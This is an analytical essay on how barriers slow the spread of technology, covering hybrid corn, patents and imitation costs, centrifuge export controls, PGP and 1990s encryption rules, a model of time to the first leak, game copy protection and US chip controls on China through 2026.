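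Once seed was available, how quickly and how widely farmers adopted hybrid corn depended mainly on how much they could gain. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest on land that was already productive. Larger gains were also easier to notice. Farmers doubted the new seed at first, and almost none planted a whole crop with it on the first try, so they switched sooner when the trial plot showed a clear difference. On the western edge of the Corn Belt, where yields were low and unpredictable, hybrids were profitable only on irrigated or better land, and adoption levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent.

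Suppose hybrids yield 15 per cent more and the seed costs an extra two bushels an acre. A farmer whose land yields 40 bushels an acre gains six and keeps four after paying for the seed. A farmer whose land yields 20 gains three and keeps one. If a barrier adds one bushel to the cost, the first farmer loses a quarter of the benefit and the second loses all of it. The same increase in access cost thus deters people with little to gain and hardly affects those with the most to gain.

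The corn data only partly explain why adoption was slower in some places. Griliches acknowledged that poor people and poor corn went together in the United States, so it was hard to tell whether low profits or poverty had slowed adoption. He pointed to the western plains, where adoption was slow although farmers were not especially poor, as evidence that profit mattered in its own right. He later described time in the adoption curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises with time for reasons the formula does not include. A slow curve could therefore reflect a barrier, a small benefit or a lack of suppliers.

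### How adoption lags have changed

Industrial companies could be much slower than Iowa's farmers. The economist Edwin Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that important new techniques in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing generally took more than ten years from their first commercial use to reach every major American firm in the industry, and that some firms waited decades.

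Technology has also crossed borders faster over time. Of the technologies that American companies passed to their subsidiaries in other developed countries, about 27 per cent were less than five years old in most of the 1960s, compared with about 75 per cent between 1969 and 1978. Mansfield attributes much of the change to the spread of multinational companies. These were willing transfers within a company, so they show how short the lag can be when the owner wants to share a technology, but not how quickly a rival could get it against the owner's wishes.

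Mansfield adds that firms and countries that begin late tend to replace their old methods faster once they begin. In the corn data, by contrast, the states that started late were also slow, probably because poor growing conditions and small farms reduced both the seed companies' interest and the farmers' gains. If a barrier holds back a country that would gain a great deal from a technology, that country might later make up part of the lost time by learning what worked elsewhere and skipping the versions that failed.

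### What it costs to imitate a rival

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited period, in exchange for publishing how it works. Rivals may still sell a competing product if they find a design the patent does not cover. Patents therefore offer a fairly direct test of what happens when the law makes it more expensive to follow an inventor, but still possible.

Mansfield ran the test with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in a study published in 1981. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. Other firms had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. The cost included research, prototypes, factories and equipment, the start of production and marketing, and any work needed to get around a patent. The time ran from the start of the imitator's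 research to the day its product went on sale.

On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. But for about half the products, it cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much. For about one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating. These imitations were no better than the originals. Often the innovator knew more about making such products, and that knowledge was not in its patents.

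Mansfield (1984) reports in *R&D and Innovation* that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent across 33 products, but the increase varied widely. It was below 20 per cent for 23 products, while for six the patents at least doubled the imitator's cost. The median increase was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, 10 per cent for chemicals and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. A rival could often analyse an unpatented drug cheaply and start making it, so a patent blocked the easiest way to imitate it.

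If an innovator spends $10 million on a product that a rival could imitate for $6 million, the median patent raises the rival's cost to about $6.7 million. That deters a rival that expects to earn $6.5 million, but not one that expects $9 million. A patent that doubled the cost to $12 million would deter both. Mansfield and his colleagues found that products were less likely to attract an imitator within four years when imitation cost more relative to innovation, but most patents didn't raise the cost enough to matter much.

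Rivals had imitated about 60 per cent of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of their introduction. The firms' own estimates of delay are a more direct measure of the patents' effect. Firms thought patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half the innovations, and had delayed the first imitator by at least four years for about 15 per cent. An average would hide how much the delay varied.

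These estimates come from interested parties describing what might have happened, and the products that firms patent are not typical. For the unpatented products, the median estimate was that a patent would have raised the cost of imitation by only 6 per cent. For two products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish a secret that imitators could use.

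Patents also served to encourage innovation, not just to stop imitators. The firms said they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection, although outside the drug industry the share was below a quarter. Even a short head start, or a modest increase in rivals' imitation costs, may have persuaded them to invest.

Most of the increases in the study were small, so it provides little evidence about a barrier that multiplies a follower's costs several times. It also covers only legal imitation. Illegal copying can be hard to detect, particularly when the secret is a production process. Mansfield found that American firms were more hesitant to send new processes abroad than new products, because they had trouble telling whether a foreign firm was illegally copying a process inside its factory.

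### Uranium centrifuges under export control

A uranium enrichment plant presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Natural uranium is mostly a heavier form that cannot sustain a chain reaction, with a small share of a lighter form that can. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier form moves outwards, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in the lighter form. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, a plant runs it through many in sequence. The same technology can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so governments restrict exports of centrifuges and the parts and materials used to build them.

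The nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that export controls can no longer prevent a determined state from enriching uranium. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies, and concluded that nearly all states could make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or any materials they could be denied through export controls.

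In an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions*, Kemp says he and his colleagues examined 21 centrifuge programmes and spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He says technology was a barrier at first but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. The machine tools and engineering skills a programme needed had been rare in the 1950s, when the United States designed its nonproliferation policy, but had since become common. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" and thought many or most developing countries could now do the same.

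His argument depends on how little enrichment a state needs. Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners, began with simple aluminium and steel centrifuges and by 2004 had developed far more efficient ones from carbon fibre. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the early models did at most one separative work unit (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, while the later ones approached a hundred. A state limited to the simple design would need roughly a hundred times as many machines for the same output. That would ruin a company that sells reactor fuel, but a state that wants material for a few bombs needs much less output and does not have to make a profit, so the old machines may be an adequate substitute.

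Controls on the best equipment can therefore preserve a commercial lead without preventing proliferation. The requirements for a simple centrifuge stayed the same while more countries became able to meet them.

The reply to Kemp is that a country may still take a long time to master a technology within its reach. A programme must train people, find out why rotors fail and keep thousands of parts working together. If it can't buy a component or hire an experienced engineer, it has to solve the problem itself, which takes time even when it succeeds. Export controls could therefore delay a state by years, and a list of the countries that controls stopped would not show that delay.

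Kemp accepts part of this reply. He told MIT News that states still have to know how to run a research programme, and that political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003, and possibly Iraq. He also said that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Under an embargo, a badly managed state may depend on buying a part that an organised state could make itself. If he is right, controls delay the least competent programmes most, and these may not be the ones other governments fear most.

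A count of successful programmes also cannot show how long controls delayed them, and it omits countries that never began because the project looked too expensive. Kemp provides strong evidence against the claim that controls make centrifuges unattainable. Controls may still have delayed particular countries by several years, though it is hard to say how long the delays were or how much of them bad management would have caused anyway.

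An embargo may also make a centrifuge programme harder to discover if it persuades a capable state to make everything at home. Buying parts abroad risks attracting attention, which gives foreign governments one of their better chances of finding out about a clandestine programme. Kemp argues that such programmes are otherwise enormously difficult to detect.

Most of the countries that could have used centrifuges to make nuclear weapons never did. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed the technology but did not go on to make weapons. Kemp credits this restraint to security, trade and the stigma attached to nuclear weapons, and would rather governments addressed the reasons states want a bomb. Peter Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American experts have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and he doubts that one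 article will settle the dispute. Low demand may have kept the ceiling of the adoption curve for nuclear weapons far below the number of states able to build them.

### Tacit knowledge

Engineers who have built a centrifuge know things that are missing from the drawings. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down, such as which small fault to worry about or when to abandon an experiment. Others usually learn it by working alongside someone who has it. Tacit knowledge helps explain why some of the products in Mansfield's sample cost as much to imitate as to invent, even after a patent had disclosed the design.

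A follower can build up such knowledge by doing its own research. Mansfield observes that countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making that industry's new products relatively quickly, even those invented elsewhere. Their researchers can judge what a rival has done and adapt it. Hiring people who already have the experience is quicker, so anything that discourages them from moving may slow a technology's spread.

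Data on AI jobs in the United States offer some evidence of this. In *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024) divided the country into areas within which people commute to work. They defined AI hotspots as areas whose researchers had produced at least 1,000 AI papers and patents before 2007. They used about 200 million online job advertisements to track demand for AI skills from 2007 to 2019.

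The share of jobs requiring AI skills grew more slowly in areas farther from their nearest AI hotspot. For an area 200 kilometres farther away, the shortfall over seven years was 17 per cent of the growth in a typical area. For software application developers, it was 27 per cent. Distance from places that published AI papers mattered two to four times as much as distance from places that held AI patents. The evidence was weaker for jobs that only used AI than for jobs that involved AI research or adapting AI to new purposes.

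State borders explained about 20 per cent of the effect of distance, although no law prevents an engineer from moving between American states. In other work cited by the study, Americans were three times as likely to move to a county in their own state as to one equally far away in another, apparently because they feel attached to their state. If that attachment keeps AI specialists near the hotspots, their knowledge stays there too.

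Hunt and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and they did not measure tacit knowledge. The effect of borders remained when they controlled for migration from the hotspots, which counts against the theory unless their migration data were too coarse to detect the moves that mattered. They found no effect of travel time or time zones once they accounted for distance, so difficulty in meeting or calling collaborators is an unlikely cause. Links between branches of the same company did not explain the result either.

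In an earlier draft, Bessen, Cockburn and Hunt (2022) argued more confidently that specialists were unwilling to move far from a hotspot except to another hotspot. They found an effect of distance in advertisements placed by employment agencies, but not in those placed by employers themselves. Because firms tend to use agencies when they struggle to hire locally, the team took the difference as indirect evidence that a shortage of specialists was holding firms back.

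A study of laboratories on a Paris university campus, which Hunt and colleagues also cite, suggests that distance matters most before people have begun to work together. When the university moved laboratories between 1997 and 2014, researchers who had already collaborated kept working together after they moved apart, while those who became neighbours started many new collaborations. A restriction on travel or hiring might therefore do more to prevent new exchanges of know-how than to end existing ones.

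The job advertisements date from a time when few AI products worked without adaptation, and a firm that wanted to use AI often had to hire someone who could write software. Hosted access has since removed that need for many users, so distance from a hotspot probably hinders them less. Hosted access is much less help to a laboratory that wants to train its own frontier model, because it still needs people who have done something similar before.

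## Encryption software in the 1990s: controlling something that can be copied

Know-how spreads slowly because each person has to learn it, but anyone can send a finished program around the world in seconds. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop people from sending encryption software abroad. This software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence.

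The controls were meant to protect American intelligence gathering. The federal appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999) quotes a senior State Department official who said that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets, such as armies, terrorists and drug smugglers, keep information from the United States.

President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but the new rules were still strict. Posting encryption software on a website counted as exporting it, unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. The rules exempted most software that was already public or available from foreign sources, but not encryption software, so the government controlled American encryption programs even when foreigners had a substitute.

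Books were the main gap in the rules. Programmers write software as text, called source code, which a program called a compiler turns into something a computer can run. The rules covered encryption source code on a floppy disk but not the same code on paper, although the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan.

### How PGP left the country

The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991. He later told a Senate subcommittee that he had written it from published research and released it because he feared that Congress would make such software illegal (*Zimmermann's Senate testimony*, 1996).

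PGP spread abroad almost immediately. A friend of Zimmermann's posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, tagged "US only". Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he had thought the tag controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory. Volunteers around the world offered to improve the program, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version in about ten languages. The US Customs Service investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without an indictment. He believes the investigation made PGP more popular.

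Other people wanted a copy they could use without breaking American law. MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) announced that students at the University of Bremen had scanned it. The book's foreword warned that exporting it might be illegal, but international distributors seemed to ignore the warning. Hortmann, a mathematician at the university, planned to correct most of the scanning errors with a partly automatic process and use the compiler to find the rest. He kept every intermediate file to prove that the code came from the book and not from an illegal download.

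The next scanning project was much larger. In 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling about 6,000 pages. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that a Norwegian activist, Ståle Schumacher, and others had bought the books and brought them to Norway. By then a copy, presumably exported illegally, was already on a Dutch server. According to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), more than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours on the work. They finished the last damaged pages at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands, and by mid-August the code was on a University of Oslo website. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* said it was unclear whether American courts had accepted this form of export.

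Schumacher and Teun Nijssen, of Tilburg University, scanned the next version, PGP 5.5, by themselves. It took them roughly 100 hours between Christmas and 5 January, according to a letter from Nijssen made public in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998). Their scanner had an automatic page feeder. The new books used clearer type, with visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, and came with a program for correcting scanning errors. Nijssen denied that the company had given them special help, but guessed that someone there had tested the scanning before printing the books.

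The labour needed to get around the rule fell by about 90% in five months. The rule mainly delayed people who wanted to obey it. They waited about two months for PGP 5.0, from when the books were published in mid-June until the software was posted in Oslo, while anyone willing to use the Dutch copy had it sooner.

### The Bernstein case and the end of the controls

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that took up fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, a set of instructions in English or his academic paper about it. It dropped the licence requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

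Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a protest. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output from which nobody can practically recover the input. He thought the distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a hash function, as he did with Snuffle.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein by two judges to one. It held that source code was speech under the First Amendment because cryptographers use it to explain their methods precisely to one another. The majority rejected the government's argument that code was different because it could also control a computer. It found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking, and lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with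 national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the president, and courts could not review the final decision.

In the ruling, which the court later withdrew, the majority expressed no opinion on compiled programs, the form in which companies sell most software. It did find that the rules had hindered research, because some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming future licence applications.

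The decision lasted less than five months. In September 1999, the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Before the rehearing took place, the government issued a regulation in January 2000 that allowed the Commerce Department to exempt publicly available encryption source code from licensing, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The appeals court sent the case back, and in 2003 the trial judge ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, the legal right to bring his remaining claims. His victories in the lower court and on appeal put pressure on the government, but they left no binding appeals ruling that the controls were unconstitutional.

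*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the end of the controls to the spread of cryptographic knowledge through academic papers and open-source software, and to pressure from industry. Zimmermann had made the industry's case to the Senate in 1996, complaining that Americans could import good foreign encryption but couldn't export their own. He had an interest in the outcome, since by then he ran a company that sold encryption products. The lawsuit may at least have influenced the timing, because the government changed the rules while the case was awaiting rehearing.

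### Strong encryption for experts, weak encryption for everyone else

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, which is true if the aim was to keep strong encryption from foreigners determined to have it. From 1991 onward, a careful foreign user could get PGP and had to do little more than find it and learn to use it.

The controls had more effect on ordinary products. Sameer Parekh's company, C2Net, hired developers abroad so that it could sell strong encryption there. Financial Cryptography quotes him as writing that most companies had instead sold "broken products" to their foreign customers. This is a harsh description of his competitors, but weak "export-grade" versions were common, and a customer who bought a program for some other purpose was unlikely to check the strength of its encryption.

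These versions were weak because their keys were short. A key of *k* bits has 2*ᵏ* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The American government's own standard, DES, used 56-bit keys. Zimmermann told the Senate about a design by Michael Wiener, a Canadian researcher, for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in an average of three and a half hours. A $10 million version would take 21 minutes. Many export products of the 1990s used 40-bit keys, which have 1/65,536 as many possible values. At the $1 million machine's speed, finding one would take about a fifth of a second on average.

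The weak versions outlasted the export rules because software makers kept export-grade options in their products so that new programs could still communicate with old ones. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that allowed an attacker who could intercept a connection to make a browser and a website use export-grade keys, then break the keys and read the traffic. This put Americans at risk too, although the rules were never supposed to weaken their encryption.

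The controls were not the only reason most people did without strong encryption. In a comment on the Financial Cryptography post, James Donald argued that hardly anyone wanted a tool that made them think about encryption, and that encryption succeeded when programs such as Skype used it invisibly. If he is right, most email would have stayed unencrypted even without the export rules. The rules probably mattered more for products such as browsers, where the manufacturer chose the encryption for users.

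The controls may therefore have helped intelligence agencies most against the least careful foreign targets, who relied on whatever software came with their computers and whose messages remained easier to read. Targets who expected surveillance could download PGP.

### What copying changes

The economists Goldfarb and Tucker point out in *Digital Economics* that people can copy digital goods at zero cost and transport them for almost nothing. Such goods are also often non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The owner of a copied program, unlike the owner of a stolen centrifuge, still has the original and may not notice the copying.

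The owner of a program also cannot get it back once it has been widely copied. A government can deport a migrant or seize a shipment of machine parts, but to recall a program that thousands of people have, it would have to find and delete every copy. The Customs investigation of Zimmermann could threaten him with prison, but it could not remove PGP from computers in Europe.

One person who obtains a program can therefore supply everyone else. If 1,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of getting across a border, ten will cross on average. If they each have the same chance of obtaining a program that they will share, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. If a stronger barrier cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the average number who cross the border falls by nine-tenths, to one, but the chance that someone obtains the program falls only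 to 63 per cent.

Publishing a program's source code can teach people to write similar software as well as give them the program itself. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recalls a 2004 conversation with Robert Morris, who had retired from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. Morris told him that the agency had been particularly worried that PGP's source code would teach many people to write strong encryption. The account relies on Zimmermann's memory of the remark, but the worry was reasonable because source code, unlike a centrifuge drawing, contains every step needed to make the program work.

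PGP also ran on personal computers that people already owned, so the government couldn't slow its use by restricting hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that open-weight AI models raise the same problem as encryption software did. The comparison is closest for small models, since the largest need far more computing power than most people have.

### Distance when shipping is free

If sending a program abroad costs nothing, distance might no longer matter. Blum and Goldfarb (2006), in *Does the internet defy the law of gravity?*, tested this with a gravity model of Americans' visits to foreign websites. They looked at digital products consumed online, which had no shipping costs, and controlled for factors including language, income and the number of immigrants from each country.

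Americans still visited more websites from nearby countries, but only for products that depend on taste, such as music, games and pornography. For these, a 1 per cent increase in distance reduced visits by 3.25 per cent. At that elasticity, a country twice as far away would get about a tenth as many visits. Distance had no statistically detectable effect for products that depend much less on taste, such as software.

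Goldfarb thinks the most likely explanation is that people in neighbouring countries tend to have similar tastes. Distance in a gravity equation can therefore reflect differences in taste as well as the cost of moving something. A song may appeal only to people who know the language or the style, but an encryption program does the same job in any country.

Goods that sellers must still post fall in between. *There goes gravity* (Lendle, Olarreaga and colleagues, 2012) compared trade on eBay with ordinary trade in the same types of goods among the same 62 countries. Distance reduced trade on eBay too, but the effect was 65 per cent smaller.

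These results concern natural distance rather than government barriers, and Blum and Goldfarb counted website visits, not copies of programs. Still, the results suggest that distance does little to help a government slow the spread of useful software. For PGP, the main remaining obstacles were legal risk and the effort of learning to use it.

### How long until the first leak

Since one leak can supply everyone, the time until the first leak matters more than the total number of leaks. A simple model gives this time. Suppose *n* people or organisations hold a secret program, and each has the same hazard rate *h*, the chance per year that it leaks the program if it has not already done so. A single holder keeps the secret for *T* years with probability e^(−*hT*). If the holders are independent, the chance that all of them do so is the product of *n* such terms:

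chance of no leak by year *T* = e^(−*nhT*)

The mean time to the first leak is 1/(*nh*). The median, the time by which the chance of a leak reaches 50 per cent, is about 0.69/(*nh*). It is shorter than the mean because a few secrets last a very long time and raise the average. The table shows the results when each holder has a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year.

| Holders | Mean time to first leak | Median time | Chance of a leak within 1 year | Chance of a leak within 5 years |
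|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 years | 6.9 years | 10% | 39% |
| 10 | 5 years | 3.5 years | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 33% | 86% |

Doubling the number of holders halves both the mean and the median time to a leak, so the owner must halve each holder's risk to keep the secret for as long. With ten holders, keeping the chance of a leak within five years below 10 per cent would require a hazard rate of about 0.2 per cent a year for each holder, a tenth of the rate in the table.

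PGP never had a realistic chance of staying in the United States, because any American could download it. If 10,000 Americans had it, and each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of sending it abroad, the first copy would leave after about five weeks on average, and people abroad could then copy it themselves. By contrast, if 10,000 people each had the same yearly chance of crossing a border, only about ten would cross in a year.

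The model assumes that leaks are independent, but holders often fail together. If ten companies protect a program with the same security software, a single flaw may expose them all. Suppose that flaw is the only danger, and attackers have a 2 per cent chance of finding it each year. The mean time to the first leak is then 50 years, instead of the five the formula gives, and adding another ten companies with the same software doesn't shorten it. The formula can underestimate the time to the first leak when the holders share their main weakness.

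Holders also have different hazard rates, and attackers look for the weakest holder. The sum of the individual rates then replaces *nh*. Nine holders at 0.5 per cent a year and one at 15.5 per cent have the same total as ten at 2 per cent, so the mean time is again five years. Making the nine careful holders perfectly secure would raise it only to about six and a half. The hazard rate can also rise over time, because attackers may try harder as the program becomes more valuable or learn from failed attempts, though it can fall if defenders learn faster.

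A leak doesn't always make a program available to everyone. A spy agency that steals a program may keep it secret, since publishing it would help rivals and reveal the theft. The first leak would then give the program to one new actor, and the general public might not get it until much later. Similarly, a state that steals AI weights has little reason to share them. The leaked copy may also be out of date by the time it spreads, so a barrier may be worth having even if it always fails eventually.

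### Copy protection on video games

Game publishers depend on barriers of this kind. They sell a game to anyone who will pay, so they can't keep the file secret. Many add Denuvo, a program meant to stop unauthorised copies from running. Once somebody cracks the protection and shares the result, others can play without paying.

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much these cracks cost publishers. He studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, an online game shop, from September 2014 to the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He used customer reviews and player counts in place of sales figures.

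Volckmann compared the sales of otherwise similar games, some of which lost their Denuvo protection within days while others kept it for months. He relied on what he called the "randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", in a passage that TweakTown quotes. Comparing protected games with unprotected ones could be misleading, because publishers may choose to protect the games they expect to sell best. According to heise online's *Games*, neither price nor customer ratings predicted which games crackers would get to first. This supports his method, although crackers might still have chosen their targets for reasons that also affected sales.

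Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week reduced a game's revenue by about 20 per cent, one after six weeks reduced it by about 5 per cent, and one after twelve weeks made practically no difference. Slashdot gives the average loss as 19 per cent, while heise online gives a mean of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent over the first twelve weeks.

If a game would earn $10 million uncracked, a crack in the first week would cost the publisher about $2 million, and a crack after six weeks would cost about $500,000. Delaying the crack is worth about $1.5 million, even though the protection eventually fails. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might gain sales from customers who dislike it.

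His estimates cover publishers' revenue, so they don't show how many people played a pirated copy. Some people who played one would never have bought the game, so the barrier may have delayed many more players than the lost sales suggest. Reviews and player counts are also imperfect measures of revenue, especially if a crack changes how often paying customers write reviews.

Delaying free copies of a game is valuable because a game earns most of its money soon after release, and some players would rather pay than wait. An encryption program stays useful for much longer. A foreigner who waited two months for a legal copy of PGP 5.0 could then use it for years, so the delay gave anyone who wanted to read that person's messages only two extra months to do so.

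## US chip controls on China since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy and the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own. These controls rely on the fact that a smuggled chip supplies only the person who ends up with it, whereas anyone who obtains a program can copy it for everyone else. In 2026 the United States relaxed some of the controls, but the Chinese government then kept out most of the chips that Washington had approved.

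### Why chips are easier to control than software

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips that Chinese laboratories want to import. The factories that make such chips depend on equipment from a few suppliers, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A government that can persuade or compel these companies controls much of the world's supply of these chips.

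Laboratories also need chips in large numbers. If Chinese companies wanted a million chips and smugglers brought in 2 per cent of them, the 20,000 that arrived might be enough for one laboratory to train a strong model, but not to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. A barrier that stops 98 per cent of chips therefore achieves most of what its supporters want. The same success rate against attempts to copy a program may achieve nothing, because a single successful copy can be duplicated.

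Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims authority over certain goods, including many chips, made abroad with American technology, software or tools. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China chips above certain performance limits, computers containing those chips, or some chipmaking equipment. The bureau also restricted the help Americans could give to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains in its background section that officials feared China would use advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, design weapons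 and carry out mass surveillance. It adds that they restricted equipment because domestic factories would give China another way to get the same chips.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that stayed under the limits because they exchanged data with each other more slowly. In October 2023 the bureau changed the limits, restricted more equipment, and extended the licence requirement to many other countries through which chips might reach China.

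The December 2024 rule extended the controls to more of the supply chain, including high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit close to a processor and supply it with data quickly. A Chinese company that can make a good processor still needs this memory to build a competitive AI chip. The rule also covered more chipmaking equipment, including some from foreign suppliers, and the software keys that unlock design programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that China was by then responding to the earlier restrictions by building factories and funding its own toolmakers. The bureau also conceded that narrow controls tend to be more complex than broad ones, which may help explain why it had to revise its rules so often.

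In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such exports. Under the new rule, they would review applications case by case for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fell below both limits.

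The exporter had to meet several conditions:

- Its sales to China could not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment before it left the country.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

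The volume cap applies to each product separately. If Nvidia had supplied American customers with 1.2 million H200s, it could send China up to 600,000. Once American customers stop buying H200s in favor of newer chips, the cap for China stops growing.

On their way to China, the chips also had to enter the United States, where they faced a 25 per cent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

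In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules again, mainly targeting Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. The new rule also affected chip factories, which already had to presume that an advanced chip from a designer without American approval was a restricted AI chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule left factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption. BIS also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip limits, which it had already said it would not enforce.

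Congress was considering further restrictions in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence legislation, which had not yet passed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment and require foreign suppliers to get American permission before servicing restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft would have banned such servicing.

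### Beijing's barrier

Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first, even after the US licensed their sale. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more buyers had licences but that deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

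By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already passed US export controls and were awaiting Beijing's approval. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If five had, their total would be 50,000, a twelfth of the number in storage.

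Chinese officials were worried about depending on American technology. According to an earlier report cited by CNA, they might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models. They wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (answering users' requests). American officials had approved far more, allowing exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). RadarOnline is not a strong source, and it notes that the records don't show how many of these chips arrived.

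In mid-2026, China's limit on the H200 trade was probably tighter than the American one and so determined how many chips got through. American policy therefore probably doesn't explain the whole shortage. The American limit still mattered for Blackwell chips, which the United States had never allowed companies to sell to China.

Nvidia then stopped selling the chips. In the quarter to 25 October, it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, confirmed on 17 November that shipments had ended but did not explain why.

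### From higher cost to delay

The earlier calculation of delay from halving times also works with a yearly rate. If the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls *g*-fold every year, and a barrier multiplies that cost by *k* for Chinese laboratories, the delay for a laboratory with a fixed budget is:

delay in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is an illustration, not a published estimate. The table gives the delay in months for barriers of different sizes. A *k* of 1.25 corresponds to the H200 tariff if buyers pay all of it and chips are their only cost.

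| Yearly fall in cost (*g*) | *k* = 1.25 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3 | 14 | 30 |
| 3-fold | 2 | 12 | 25 |
| 6-fold | 1 | 7 | 15 |
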